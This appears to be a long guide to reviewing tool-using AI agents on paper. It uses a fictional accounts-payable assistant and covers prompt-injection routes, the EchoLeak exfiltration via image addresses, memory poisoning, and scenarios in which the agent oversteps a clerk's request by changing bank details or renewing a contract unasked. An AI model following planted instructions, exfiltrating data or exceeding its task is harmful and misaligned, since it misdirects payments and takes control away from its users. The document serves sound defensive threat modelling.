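# Reviewing tool-using AI systems on paper: matching threats to security controls

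## What it means to review a tool-using AI system on paper

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, databases, web browsers and payment systems, so their output can trigger actions. A tool is any function that ordinary software can carry out in response to the model's output, such as looking up a customer record or sending a message. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task.

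A paper review of a tool-using AI system is a security assessment in which the reviewer works from documents and configuration exports, without running attacks or touching a live system. The reviewer looks for two kinds of harm. Much of the text these systems work on comes from outsiders, who can write it to steer the model. The model can also do more than its user asked with no outsider involved.

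### The tool-call loop

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. Suppose the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. The software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (here, the calendar tool and today's date). Ordinary software carries out the call and appends the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and produces a second tool call, for an email containing the schedule. The software sends the email and adds the confirmation to the context,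 and the model writes a short reply to the user.

The model itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract under which the model emits a request and other code runs the operation. The gap between request and execution matters to a reviewer because software placed there can inspect the request and refuse it. Who can place software there depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the provider's machines. *Handle tool calls* explains that a server tool's result goes directly into the model's response, so the customer's code cannot intervene.

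Most agents also take in text from other places. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the context. Persistent memory is storage that an agent writes to in one session and reads in a later one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface between agents and tools that lets developers attach an outside tool without writing a custom connection for it.

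Agents also differ in how much the model controls what they do. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, describes a range from workflows whose steps a programmer has fixed in code to fully conversational agents, whose next step depends only on the model's reasoning and the conversation so far. The reviewer has to know where a system falls in this range, because a fixed sequence has far fewer paths to examine.

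### Why content can steer the model

Prompt injection is content that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails the information to an accounting department. A single malicious file could direct a naive version of that agent to read other files and email their contents to the attacker. The attacker does not need to log in, only to supply untrusted content, meaning any text, file or data that someone other than the system's owner or authorised user could have written or altered. Some authors call this attack indirect prompt injection and reserve "direct" for cases where a user types the instructions in; Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not make this distinction.

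The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, a much older fault in web applications. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built website, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into a form field and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database can never run the input as a command.

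In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the cure for SQL injection works by enforcing a real difference in how a database processes commands and data. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's file. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark off the sections that hold data, or run a detector over incoming text. In David C's view, each of these tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can make an attack less likely to succeed, but how much less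 has to be measured.

He suggests borrowing a different idea from older security work, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so the designer should assume that it will sometimes fail and limit the harm. The designer should therefore plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

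This argument rests on how current models work and does not prove that no cure can exist. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly fixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they rely on the current class of models. But they hold that a *system* may stay secure even if its model is vulnerable, provided the design restricts what the agent can do once it has taken in untrusted content.

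Both positions lead the reviewer to distinguish model-dependent controls from enforced ones. A model-dependent control works only if a model behaves or classifies correctly, so it makes a failure less likely but can't rule it out. An enforced control runs in ordinary software outside the model and holds whatever the model outputs, as long as it is built and configured correctly. For example, an instruction telling the calendar assistant to write only to colleagues is model-dependent, while a mail server that rejects every outside address is an enforced control on the same behaviour.

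### Harm with no attacker

OWASP describes threat modelling, the general method behind a paper review, as analysis "from an adversarial perspective", which is too narrow for agents because they can also expose private information by mistake, without an attacker. The calendar assistant might send the whole week's schedule, including private appointments, when the user asked for one day, or choose the wrong recipient from two colleagues with the same first name.

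The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Cyber Threat* defines a threat as any circumstance or event with the potential to do harm through an information system, for example by disclosing or modifying information without authorization. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers harm caused by an agent's mistakes. OWASP also warns that agents go beyond predefined actions, chain tools in unexpected ways and can act on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces as if they were fact. But its guide mostly treats this behavior as an opening for attackers, and a reviewer who relied on it alone would miss mistakes that involve no attacker.

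Planted instructions and overstepping by the model need separate entries in a review because they respond to different controls. A detector for planted instructions won't stop a model from misreading an honest request. Limiting which addresses the assistant can write to helps in both cases, because the limit applies whether an outsider or the model's own error caused the action. To assess the risk of planted content, the reviewer asks who could have written each piece of text that enters the context. To assess the risk of overstepping, the reviewer compares what the task requires with what the tools permit, since any access beyond what the task needs could cause harm.

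### The basic vocabulary

Security reviewers use a few everyday words with fixed meanings. The definitions here come mostly from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), which reproduces the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 word for word.

An asset is anything that has value to the organisation. Information and business processes are primary assets, and the assets that support them include hardware, software and staff. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that can result in harm. A vulnerability is a weakness, in an asset or in a control, that a threat can exploit. For the calendar assistant, the private appointments are an asset, and an outsider who plants instructions in a meeting invitation is a threat. The vulnerability is that the assistant both reads invitations from anyone and has a tool that can write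 to any address.

The standard's list of terms does not define "risk", but NIST's glossary entry *risk* has a usable definition: a measure that typically depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. A security control can therefore reduce risk by making the harm less likely, as when a model is trained to ignore planted instructions, or by making it less severe, as when the assistant loses access to private appointments.

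The standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. For matching controls to threats, it is more practical to define a control narrowly, as a measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses a particular path to harm. The standard also cautions that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, and that a security policy by itself can only maintain risk, whereas compliance with the policy can modify it. Both cautions matter in a paper review, because a sentence in a policy file states an intention, and the reviewer still has to look for the software or procedure that carries it out.

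The standard sorts controls by when they act:

- Preventive controls aim to stop an incident from occurring. The mail server that rejects outside addresses is one.
- Detective controls act when an incident occurs, for example an alert when the assistant writes to an address it has never used before.
- Corrective controls act afterwards, such as a procedure for cutting off the assistant's access and telling the people affected.

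The mix of controls should depend on the harm. An organisation can restore a deleted calendar entry from a backup, but it cannot undo a stranger's reading of an email, so it has to rely mainly on preventive controls for disclosure.

### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system" to highlight security and privacy concerns. A representation can be a diagram, a table of permissions or a written description, so the method does not require a running system. The Manifesto organises the work around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their wording and purpose.

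Answering "What are we working on?" requires a picture of the system that everyone involved agrees on. Data flow diagrams are common, though Shostack accepts other forms. For an agent, the picture should show each trust boundary, which is a point where data or requests pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees. For example, the text of a meeting invitation crosses a trust boundary when it enters the model's context.

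Shostack prefers the plain question "What can go wrong?" to one about threats because people then argue less over what counts as a threat. The broader wording also covers mistakes that involve no attacker. Reviewers often use published threat lists when answering it to catch problems they would otherwise forget.

Adding a control is only one answer to the question "What are we going to do about it?" An organisation can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Eliminating it may mean taking a tool away from the agent.

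Shostack's last question is "Did we do a good job?", which covers whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Manifesto's version is "a good enough job", which he attributes to its focus on organisations new to the practice. He sees the benefit of the change but worries that it draws attention away from the longer view, because "good enough" is hard to assess. In a review on paper, answering either version means making checks that a second reader can repeat, such as whether every tool in the permission list appears in the analysis.

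One of the Manifesto's principles is that dialogue creates shared understanding and documents record it. An outside reviewer who has only documents therefore misses some of that understanding, but can recover part of it by sending the system's owner written questions and filing the answers with the other evidence.

### What the reviewer reads, leaves alone and delivers

Security reviewers were reading documents long before language models existed. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) separates examination, which is mainly reading documents, configurations and rules, from testing, which is hands-on work with systems. An examiner of that period would have read security plans, architecture diagrams and firewall rules, checking, for instance, that the rules blocked unauthorised traffic by default. A reviewer of an AI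 agent likewise reads the architecture diagram, the description of each tool and its inputs, the permissions of every account the agent uses, the model's standing instructions, the network rules, and the procedures for approval, logging and incidents.

A paper review limits contact with live systems more than some older practice does. NIST's glossary entry *Review Techniques* includes network sniffing (capturing traffic as it passes) and file integrity checking, but a paper reviewer does neither because both involve running systems. The reviewer also doesn't send trial messages to the agent, plant a test document where it might read one, or try a password found in an export. The reviewer doesn't even fetch the configuration files. Scarfone and colleagues advise leaving that to system administrators and people with similar training, so that nobody accidentally changes or deletes a setting.

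Under these restrictions, a review can give a less accurate picture of an organisation's security than testing would. Scarfone and colleagues state that documentation review shows only that direction and guidance exist, not that controls are implemented properly. A configuration export is better evidence than a policy because it contains the actual rules as of the day of the export. Neither shows how often a given model follows a planted instruction. However, testers usually work under tight limits of time and scope, and Scarfone and colleagues judge them less likely than examiners to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. They recommend combining testing with examination.

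The best reason to review a system on paper is that sometimes there is nothing to test yet. Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting, because a team that finds a risk late has fewer choices left, and changing one interface forces changes in whatever depends on it. He argues this as a practitioner and gives no figures. The argument seems plausible for agents, because moving a tool from one component to another takes minutes on a diagram but may take weeks once staff rely on it.

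In other cases the system exists but the reviewer cannot test it. The service may belong to a supplier that forbids testing, or the owner may be unwilling to risk an outage. Scarfone and colleagues warn that any direct interaction with a system can halt it unexpectedly. A successful test of an agent may also send a real email or move real money.

The reviewer delivers a set of threat scenarios and a control matrix. Each scenario describes a path from a starting condition, through named components, to a specific harm. The matrix is a table that states how each control affects each scenario, the conditions on which that effect depends, and the evidence for it. Residual risk is what could still go wrong after accounting for the listed controls, and it needs an owner in the organisation with the authority to accept or refuse it. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the residual risk,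 it may not be a good use for a language model.

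## From the architecture diagram to a list of threat scenarios

The reviewer starts with an architecture diagram, a list of who can write each input, and a list of what each tool can do. The reviewer then traces routes from inputs that outsiders can write to actions that could do harm, and writes up each route as a threat scenario. A reviewer can find only the routes that the diagram shows.

### The example system

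The worked example is a fictional assistant that helps a company's accounts-payable clerks handle invoices. Suppliers send invoices to a shared mailbox that accepts email from anyone. A clerk starts a session with a request, such as processing the morning's mail. The assistant reads the messages and passes attachments to a converter, an outside service that turns them into plain text. It looks up each supplier in the company's database and can update the supplier's record, including the bank account number. It can also fetch web pages to check a supplier's details, send email from the department's address, and keep notes from one session to the next, such as which suppliers invoice in euros.

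The assistant has no payment tool. At the end of each session, it gives the clerk a summary of every invoice, including whether the invoice matches the supplier's record. The clerk then approves invoices in a separate payment system, which sends payments once a week to the account numbers in the supplier database.

The diagram has to include whatever acts on the assistant's output, whether that is another program or a clerk reading a summary. For example, the payment system belongs in the diagram even though no tool connects to it, because if the assistant changes an account number in the database, the next payment goes to the new account.

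### Drawing the system and listing its inputs

In a data flow diagram, boxes represent people and organisations outside the system, circles represent running programs, parallel lines represent data stores, and arrows represent data moving between them. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. For an agent, the reviewer puts the model and its surrounding software in the middle, then draws an arrow inwards for each input and an arrow outwards for each tool.

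In *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026), the security architect Christian Schneider divides an agent into five zones: inputs, the model's planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. The accounts-payable assistant has the first four. In his conference slides, *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary and criticizes diagrams that show none of these boundaries.

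A stranger's email and the clerk's request reach the model through the same channel, so the reviewer draws no boundary inside the model and has to assume that any input can influence any later tool call.

For each input, the reviewer records who can write to it:

| Input | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The development team |
| The clerk's request | A signed-in clerk, who may paste in text from elsewhere |
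| Emails and attachments | Anyone |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone the site allows to post |
| Converted documents | The document's sender and the converter's operator |
| Tool descriptions | The development team, except that the converter's operator writes its own |
| Supplier records | Finance staff and the assistant, often copying what a supplier sent |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, working from any of the other inputs |
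| Error messages | Whichever program failed, sometimes quoting outside text |

The reviewer has to trace each piece of text to its original source, because where text is stored is a poor guide to who wrote it. Supplier records are in the company's own database, but a supplier chose the words in the name and address fields. The notes are also on the company's servers, but the assistant may have written them minutes after reading a stranger's email.

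Schneider lists tool descriptions among the inputs because the model reads them to decide which tool to call. They are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software. The company connects to the converter through the Model Context Protocol, so the converter's operator supplies the description and can change it.

### Listing what each tool can do

The second list covers the tools. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives questions for it, including which systems and credentials the agent can reach, which outside destinations it can send to, and which outcomes would be irreversible or difficult to detect afterwards. For the assistant, the answers look like this:

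| Tool | Identity it runs under | Side effect | Can the company undo it? | Where data can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox reader | Service account for the shared mailbox | Marks messages as read | Yes | The model's context |
| Supplier lookup | One database account for all clerks | None | Nothing to undo | The model's context |
| Supplier update | The same database account | Changes any field in any record | The record, yes; a payment already made, perhaps not | The database, then the payment system |
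| Web fetch | No login | Sends a request to an outside site | No | Any web address |
| Send email | The department's address | Delivers a message | No | Any recipient |
| Notes | Service account for one store that all clerks share | Adds or replaces a note | Yes, if someone notices | Every later session |
| Document converter | The company's key for the outside service | Uploads a document | No | The converter's operator |

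If another company hosts the model, everything in the context also goes to that company.

The identity column often contains the most useful finding. A clerk may be responsible for thirty suppliers, while the assistant uses a database account that can change every supplier's record. OpenAI makes the general point that a valid credential can give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. A reviewer can spot this mismatch by comparing an export of the account's permissions with the clerk's job description.

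The lookup tool has no side effects, but the data it reads can cause harm if another tool later sends it out. The reviewer should therefore judge a tool that reads data by the other tools available alongside it.

OpenAI also suggests finding the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome that the agent can produce before another independent decision. For the supplier update tool, this is a payment to the wrong account, not just a wrong number in the database. A clerk approves the invoice, but that approval covers only the amount and the supplier's name. The payment system takes the account number from the database, and no one makes a separate decision about it.

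### Flows that drawings tend to leave out

Data can leave a system through features that people don't usually think of as ways to send it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists several in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Any tool that makes a web request can pass information out, whether the request calls an API or loads an image. A link can do the same if a user clicks on it.

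These routes work because a web address can contain data. When the assistant fetches a page, the owner of that site receives the full address, including anything the model put in it. The web fetch tool can therefore send data as well as read it. An image in the assistant's summary creates the same flow without any tool call, because the clerk's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the summary. The diagram needs an arrow from the summary, through the browser, to the outside world.

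Data can also escape through logs. A typical log entry for a tool call includes the inputs the model filled in, which may contain bank details. Schneider's slides list logged tool inputs as one way data can escape. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, warns that sensitive information can leak through logs or monitoring dashboards. The reviewer should record who can read the logs and whether an outside company stores them.

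Error messages go back to the model and may quote the input that caused them. If the converter fails on a document and returns part of its text in the error message, the model reads text written by the document's sender. Detailed error messages also help the model, according to Willison's newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025), which therefore advises programmers to return them to coding agents.

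Long sessions add one more input, the model's own summaries. When the context is nearly full, many agents compact it by having the model summarise everything so far and continue from the summary. In 2026 Willison drew attention to a report that OpenAI had caught some models in training subverting themselves through the summaries they wrote. The reviewer should list these summaries as an input even though no outsider writes them, because a mistake or a planted instruction in a summary can affect the rest of the session.

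### The path method

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes source-sink analysis, which the company uses for ChatGPT. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The path method applies this idea to the diagram and the two lists:

1. Mark every untrusted source, meaning every input that can carry untrusted content.
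2. Mark every harmful end point. These are the places where data can leave, a record can change, or a person will rely on what the assistant wrote.
3. Trace every route from a source to an end point by following the arrows, and treat the model as a junction that connects all its inputs to all its tools. If a route writes to a store that the model reads later, mark that store as an untrusted source and trace again. Stop when a pass adds no new source.
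4. Write one threat scenario for each route.

The repetition in step 3 reveals an attack route through the notes. On the first pass, the reviewer finds a route from a stranger's email, through the model, to the notes store. The notes are therefore an untrusted source, and on the second pass the reviewer finds a route from them to the supplier update tool. This means an account number can be altered even in a session where the assistant reads no email. The procedure always finishes because a system has a limited number of stores to mark.

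Outsiders directly write three of the assistant's inputs: emails, web pages and converted documents. The possible harms fall into four groups: disclosure, an altered record, a misleading summary and a planted note. Pairing each input with each harm gives twelve combinations, before the reviewer separates the different ways data can leave. Schneider suggests asking, at every step on the route from input to harm, what could go wrong, which controls would prevent it, and what happens if they fail.

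A route can also begin without an attacker. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the untrusted source as something an attacker or an accident controls, such as a stale file. Other routes start when the model goes beyond an honest request. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract. The reviewer finds such routes by comparing each type of request with the list of tools.

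Treating the model as an open junction overstates the danger. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The path method deliberately ignores this because training is a model-dependent control. If the reviewer removed routes from the diagram because of it, the final list would not show what happens when training fails. The reviewer can account for training once the route is on the list.

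### Comparison with STRIDE, and the EchoLeak case

STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. In the component-by-component version, the reviewer asks which of the six could affect each part of the diagram.

This produces useful findings for the accounts-payable assistant. A stranger can forge a supplier's address on an email, which is spoofing. Every clerk's session uses the same database account, so the database can't show which clerk asked for a change, which is repudiation. The path method could easily miss the repudiation problem, because that problem doesn't lie on a route from an untrusted source.

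Schneider argues that component-by-component review can miss attacks that take several steps. He imagines a reviewer approving each part of an email assistant in turn. The mailbox requires authentication, the retrieval software filters what it finds, only authorised people can reach the model, and the tools have permission checks. He argues that an attack, such as his example EchoLeak, can still move through all four parts while each works as intended.

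EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse it in *EchoLeak*, using the findings of Aim Labs, the research group that reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The attack started with an email from outside the company. When the user later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval software placed that email in the context along with internal material. The model followed the email's instructions and put internal data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

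Three controls covered this route. A classifier checked incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from a list of approved domains. Reddy and Gujral show that each had a gap. The classifier did not flag the email, the filter recognised only some forms of link, and one of the approved domains hosted a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

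The link filter and the approved list both failed at their own jobs, so EchoLeak is not a case in which every component was sound. A reviewer who had asked about information disclosure at each one might have noticed. Reddy and Gujral map the relaying service to server-side request forgery, a category of fault that web security reviewers already knew. Schneider's four components also leave out the chat window, where the data escaped. His four approvals illustrate what a typical review might conclude and are not taken from a real one.

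But the case supports reviewing whole routes, because none of the three gaps was enough on its own to cause the silent leak. If the approved list had held, the image would not have loaded, and the attacker would have needed the user to click on a link. A reviewer looking only at the relaying service would have had little reason to rate it as urgent, because it was a minor concern until someone could place confidential data in the address it fetched.

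Schneider wants to add path analysis to STRIDE, and the two methods work well in sequence. The reviewer can trace the routes first and then apply the six STRIDE questions to every component and connection, including those that no route crosses.

### Layers, attack trees and threat snapshots

MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, starts from the technology. Huang argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, and struggles with the behaviour of autonomous agents. MAESTRO divides an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each. Applied to the accounts-payable assistant, the layers are:

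| Layer | What it covers in the assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier records and notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that assembles the context and handles tool calls |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and network it runs on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, dashboards and quality checks |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers |
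| 7. Agent ecosystem | The clerks and outside services it deals with |

The layers help reviewers find threats to parts of the system that don't normally carry untrusted content. At layer 4, for example, Huang lists tampering with the scripts that set up servers, a threat that would not appear on any route from an email. Schneider uses MAESTRO near the end of a review to check for parts of the architecture that his attack paths did not cover.

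Attack-path risk assessment extends the path method by scoring each route. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) demonstrate it on a healthcare assistant in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They draw a data flow diagram, apply STRIDE to each element, and arrange the resulting threats into attack-defence trees. Each tree has an attacker's goal at the top, such as leaking patient records, and below it the preconditions that give the attacker a foothold, the steps that carry out the attack, and the defences that make either harder.

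The scores come from CVSS, a public standard for rating software flaws. For each step, exploitability is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the four factors reflect how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). If the attacker has a choice of steps, the easiest one sets the score, so the reviewer takes the highest E. If the attacker needs all of them, the reviewer takes the lowest. The score for a whole route is the lower of its precondition score and its execution score.

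In Nagaraja and Bahsi's worked example, two alternative preconditions score 2.8 and 1.6, so the attacker picks the first. The execution step scores 2.1, which makes the score for the route 2.1. The severity of the harm is added only once, at the goal, where it contributes about 3.6 for a total of 5.7 out of 10.

The trees are useful because they show where attack routes meet. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that conventional attacks, attacks on the model itself and prompt injection often shared a few choke points, where one control can affect many routes.

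I would trust the scores less than the trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate a step's score by analogy when no published flaw resembles it. Their rule for complexity can also mislead, because it counts the execution step as complex if at least half of the alternative preconditions are complex. If there are two easy preconditions and the company makes one of them harder, the score for the route can fall even though an attacker could still use the other as before. The healthcare tree also treats control of the prompt channel as something an attacker must first obtain, for example by stealing a session. If a mailbox is open to anyone, a stranger meets that precondition by sending an email.

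Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) developed threat snapshots in *Breaking Agent Backbones* to compare the security of different language models. Each snapshot covers a single call to the model. It records what the agent is for, how the agent reached that point, and the full context the model would receive. It also records how the attack enters the context, what the attacker wants, and how to score the model's response.

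The reviewer builds a set of snapshots by listing the ways an attack could arrive and the attacker's possible objectives, then considering every compatible pair. Bazinska and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect delivery and name six objectives, including data theft, manipulated decisions and denial of service. The reviewer represents an attack with several steps as a chain of snapshots.

To write a snapshot, the reviewer has to record what will be in the model's context. For the assistant, a snapshot of the call just before a supplier update would show whether the stranger's email was still there. The scoring part requires a running model, so it belongs to testing. Snapshots are also designed to cover only weaknesses in the model, so they would not include the overly powerful database account. They would not include an honest mistake either, because Bazinska and colleagues limit security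 to what an adversary can exploit.

### Two quick tests

A reviewer can use two short rules to judge within minutes whether a design needs close attention. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can trick it into sending out private data. The accounts-payable assistant has all three, and the web fetch tool alone would be enough for external communication.

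Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta allows an agent to switch pairs during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A reviewer of such a design needs to know the order in which tools become available, which an ordinary diagram doesn't show.

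The trifecta covers only data theft. If the assistant could change bank details but couldn't send anything out, it would pass Willison's test and could still redirect a payment. Willison acknowledges this limit and welcomes Meta's addition of state changes.

In a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, however, he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, when this pair can do harm even without access to private data or systems. Meta's example of the pair is an agent that runs in a test environment and can't reach anything that matters. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how broadly the reviewer interprets B. The supplier database should count as a sensitive system even if every field in it were public, because payments depend on it.

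Both tests can also miss threats that develop over time. Suppose the assistant reads email in one session and only updates records in another. Each session appears to lack one of the three properties, but a note saved in the first can bring a stranger's text into the second. The tests give the right answer only if the reviewer has already marked the notes as untrusted. The results also don't cover changes made to a tool after the review.

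Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against agent mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in a response. For an accounts department, misinformation can be as costly as a hijacked tool. An assistant that could only read invoices and write summaries would satisfy the rule, but a clerk might still pay a false invoice because the assistant's summary looked correct.

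### Six scenarios for the accounts-payable assistant

Each of these six scenarios follows one route to a different kind of harm. In a full review, the reviewer would list other routes to the same harm as variants beneath each scenario, then compare the whole list with published ones such as OWASP's. Every scenario assumes no control has yet stopped it.

In scenario S1, supplier data leaves the company and cannot be recovered. A stranger sends the shared mailbox an invoice that contains planted instructions. A clerk asks the assistant to process the morning's mail, which brings the message into the model's context. The model follows the instructions, looks up other suppliers' records and sends their details out, possibly through an email, a web request or an image in its summary.

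In scenario S2, an attacker uses instructions planted in an email, a web page or a converted document to change a genuine supplier's bank details. The model follows the instructions and calls the supplier update tool to replace the account number. Some days later, a clerk approves a real invoice from that supplier, and the payment system sends the money to the new account. No confidential data has left the company, so a review that looked only for leaks would miss this scenario.

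In scenario S3, a dishonest supplier already in the database bills the company for work the supplier never did. The invoice contains no instructions for the model. The assistant converts it, finds the supplier's record and correctly tells the clerk that the names and account numbers match. The clerk takes this as a sign that the invoice is genuine and approves it. OpenAI observes that, for a system screening inputs, spotting a well-developed attack becomes as difficult as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, which here is whether the supplier did the work.

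In scenario S4, a planted note affects later sessions. An email leads the assistant to save a note saying that one supplier's invoices no longer need checking. The session ends without visible harm. Weeks later, a different clerk starts a session, and the assistant treats the note as established practice and skips the check. Because all clerks share one notes store, the note affects everyone until somebody deletes it.

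S5: The third-party tool changes after approval. The company examined the converter and its description before connecting it. Later the operator, or an intruder in the operator's systems, changes the converter or its description. A new description can give the model instructions that nobody at the company has read. A changed converter can alter the amounts and account numbers in converted invoices, while the original documents remain correct.

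S6: The assistant exceeds its task with no attacker. A clerk asks why an honest supplier's invoice doesn't match the database. The model treats the record as out of date, replaces the account number with the one on the invoice, and emails the supplier to confirm the change. The supplier had mistyped the number, so the next payment goes to the wrong account. The assistant had permission to make both tool calls, but the clerk had asked only for an explanation.

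## Published lists of threats and controls, and how they are matched

The six scenarios came from one diagram and leave out anything the reviewer did not think of. Published lists draw on experience with many systems, so a reviewer can use them to check for omissions. For each entry on a list, the reviewer names the scenario that covers it, writes a new scenario, or records why the entry doesn't apply.

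### OWASP's six screening questions

Version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide, from December 2025, lists seventeen threats. The reviewer answers six questions about the agent, and each "yes" adds a group of threats to the review. Six playbooks list measures against these groups.

| Question about the agent | Threats that a "yes" opens | Main playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviour; repudiation and untraceability | 1. Reasoning |
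| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations | 2. Memory |
| Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; insecure inter-agent protocol abuse; supply chain compromise | 3. Tools and supply chain |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing and impersonation | 4. Identity and privileges |
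| Does it need people to do its work? | Overwhelming the human reviewer; human manipulation | 5. Human oversight |
| Does it depend on several agents working together? | Agent communication poisoning; human attacks on multi-agent systems; rogue agents | 6. Multiple agents |

A cascading hallucination is a false statement that the agent stores or passes on and later treats as fact. In a privilege compromise, an attacker exploits badly managed permissions, for example by using an account that can do more than it needs to.

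For the accounts-payable assistant, the answer is "yes" to every question but the last, which leaves fourteen threats to consider. The reviewer can dismiss unexpected code execution because the assistant has no tool that runs code. OWASP puts protocol abuse under tools because it includes attacks through the Model Context Protocol, which connects the assistant to its document converter. A reviewer could dismiss this threat by mistake because its name suggests a system with several agents.

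The exercise reveals two threats that none of the six scenarios covers. One is resource overload. A stranger could send the mailbox thousands of long invoices, using up the company's allowance with the model provider while genuine invoices wait. The path method missed this because its end points don't include delay or cost. The other is overwhelming the human reviewer. OWASP gives the example of an expense-claims agent that an attacker manipulates into sending staff thousands of low-priority approval requests, until they approve fraudulent ones without checking them. Clerks who approve invoices all day could be overwhelmed in the same way. A full review would add a scenario for each threat.

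OWASP's list has no threat that matches S3, the dishonest supplier's invoice, which involves no planted instructions. The nearest is human manipulation, but OWASP describes an attacker who has compromised the agent. In its invoice-fraud example, a planted instruction makes a business assistant give the user an attacker's bank details instead of a vendor's, and the user wires the money.

That example would also be a poor guide to S2. The payment system takes the account number from the supplier database, so a false number in the assistant's summary would not redirect a payment by itself. A reviewer who copied OWASP's example would check the summary and could miss the database.

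### From a threat to a measure

OWASP's overview table connects threats to playbooks. One row reads:

| Playbook | Threats covered |
|---|---|
| 2. Preventing Memory Poisoning & AI Knowledge Corruption | Memory Poisoning, Cascading Hallucination Attacks |

Scenario S4, the planted note, is a case of memory poisoning, so the reviewer turns to Playbook 2. One of its measures is session isolation, which stops an agent from carrying unintended knowledge from one user's session to another's. The clerks who use the assistant all share one notes store, so session isolation would mean giving each clerk a separate store. The reviewer could confirm that the stores are separate from the storage configuration and the service account's permissions.

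The planted note would then reach only the clerk whose session saved it, but that clerk's later sessions would still skip the check. Session isolation therefore limits S4 without stopping it. A reviewer can find the playbook quickly but needs the diagram to work out this remaining harm.

Other measures in Playbook 2 are less specific. OWASP recommends "probabilistic truth-checking" of new knowledge against trusted sources before the agent saves it, but does not name the sources or define how close a match has to be. A company with almost any automated check could claim to do this. To apply the measure to a note about which suppliers need checking, the company would first have to decide which record to trust.

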